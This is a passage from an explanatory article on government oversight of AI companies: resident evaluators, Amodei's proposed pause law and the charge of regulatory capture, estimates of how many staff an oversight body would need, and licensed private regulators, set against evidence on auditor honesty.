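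Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator are likely to say less. A written rule on what they can share, with protection for those who follow it, would help more than additional evaluators. The 2020 aviation law similarly protected direct contact between Boeing's representatives and the FAA.

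### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to make such arrangements compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would place evaluators inside the leading AI companies and require risk assessments and outside testing. The law would let governments block dangerous training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would also guarantee evaluators time to work, which the current agreements do not appear to do.

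David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is worth taking seriously, because large companies can spread compliance costs over more revenue than small ones, so strict rules can protect them from competition. A firm that already hosts evaluators would also find it easier to obey a law modelled on its own practice. If Anthropic's staff understand AI far better than the officials who write the rules, those officials may depend on the company to tell them what is feasible.

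But the proposal would let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which would be an odd thing to seek if the company only wanted an advantage. It also targets the leading developers, not small firms. Whether AI companies captured the regulator would depend on details such as who chose, paid and could dismiss the evaluators. If the companies controlled these things, Sacks's criticism would be much stronger. A public body with its own specialists could control them instead, and would have less need to accept the companies' advice on how to write the rules.

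### How many people would AI oversight need?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine systems, eight of them American, for checking risky or complex products such as aircraft, medical software and the computer security of nuclear plants. It rated conditions in each system as low, medium or high, including how uncertain the risks were, how many outsiders could be harmed, how sensitive the information was and how hard it was to verify a company's claims. Public bodies tended to do more of the checking themselves where these ratings were high and a few companies dominated the market.

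They then took the number of public employees working on these checks and scaled it by revenue to match an American AI industry of $25 billion a year:

| Area | Actual staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Computer security of the power grid | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
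| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They concluded from this that a public body overseeing AI in a jurisdiction like the United States could need hundreds of people. In the areas most like AI, 40% to 90% of the staff were technical specialists.

Stein and colleagues call their figures rough, and the figures are very sensitive to the method. The top of the range comes from multiplying a single team of 40 people by between 31 and 50. AI's rating was also highly uncertain, at between 1.7 and 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 3. Accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear computer security 2.66. At the low end, AI would look more like the industries where the government employs few people and mostly oversees private auditors. The study also measured how many people agencies employ, not whether that was enough. The figure for aviation was 1,800, but the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only about two dozen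 engineers.

Revenue is also a poor guide to the amount of work. The AI industry is much larger than it was in 2024, and the method would increase staff in proportion even if the number of models to test stayed the same. It may be better to estimate staff from the tasks. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a model for one type of threat could take up to a dozen people, so five types could take up to 60. A public body would then need up to 360 testers if six companies released models at the same time, but up to 120 if the releases were far enough apart for each team to test three models in turn.

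Resident evaluators would add to the total. Six at each of five companies would add 30 people, while teams of 65, the number the OCC had at JPMorgan, would add 325. These sums support a range from about 100 to several hundred staff. AISI is near the bottom of that range, and its staff also do research, advise ministers and award grants. AI tools that run routine tests could reduce the number of people needed, but people would still have to decide what to test and whether to believe the results.

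### The case for licensed private regulators

If governments cannot hire enough specialists, they could license private organisations to do the work. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete on price and the quality of their rules. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licences of regulators that fell short.

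Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance would make participation voluntary. A developer that met a licensed private body's standards would get protection from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If the body did its job badly, the government could revoke its licence, and the developers it had certified would lose that protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies, at least if they expected the government to notice.

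Private regulators could avoid most of the obstacles that AISI needed special permission to get around. They could pay more, hire within days and recruit from any country. METR, for example, already pays much closer to industry rates than AISI does. Competing regulators could also try different methods at once, which is valuable when nobody yet knows the best way to test an AI model. A private regulator might also work in several countries, so companies would not have to repeat the same tests for each government.

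The main objection is that a regulator paid by the companies it checks may lose business if it is strict. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for one pollutant broke the legal limit, but the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

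That experiment is a warning against letting AI companies choose and pay their own regulators, but it also suggests that private checking can work under different rules. Hadfield and Clark's plan relies on the government to monitor results, as the Gujarat experiment relied on repeated measurements. Monitoring results is harder in AI. An engineer can measure smoke from a chimney a second time, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might one day help someone make a biological weapon. The worst outcomes are also rare, so a poor regulator could go years without one.

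Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies handle tests that need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings, while supervised private auditors check companies' management and some of their security, and run standard performance tests. They also argue that public bodies should do some audits themselves to learn how, because private auditors may keep what they learn to themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that in Britain, AISI should help write the requirements for private testing firms, and the national accreditation service should certify firms that meet them. AISI already publishes free testing software, Inspect, that other governments and private evaluators use.

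Under any of these plans, the government would need fewer specialists than if it did all the testing itself. But it would still need some who were skilled enough to repeat a private regulator's tests and find what the regulator had missed. It would have to compete with both the private regulators and the AI companies to recruit them.
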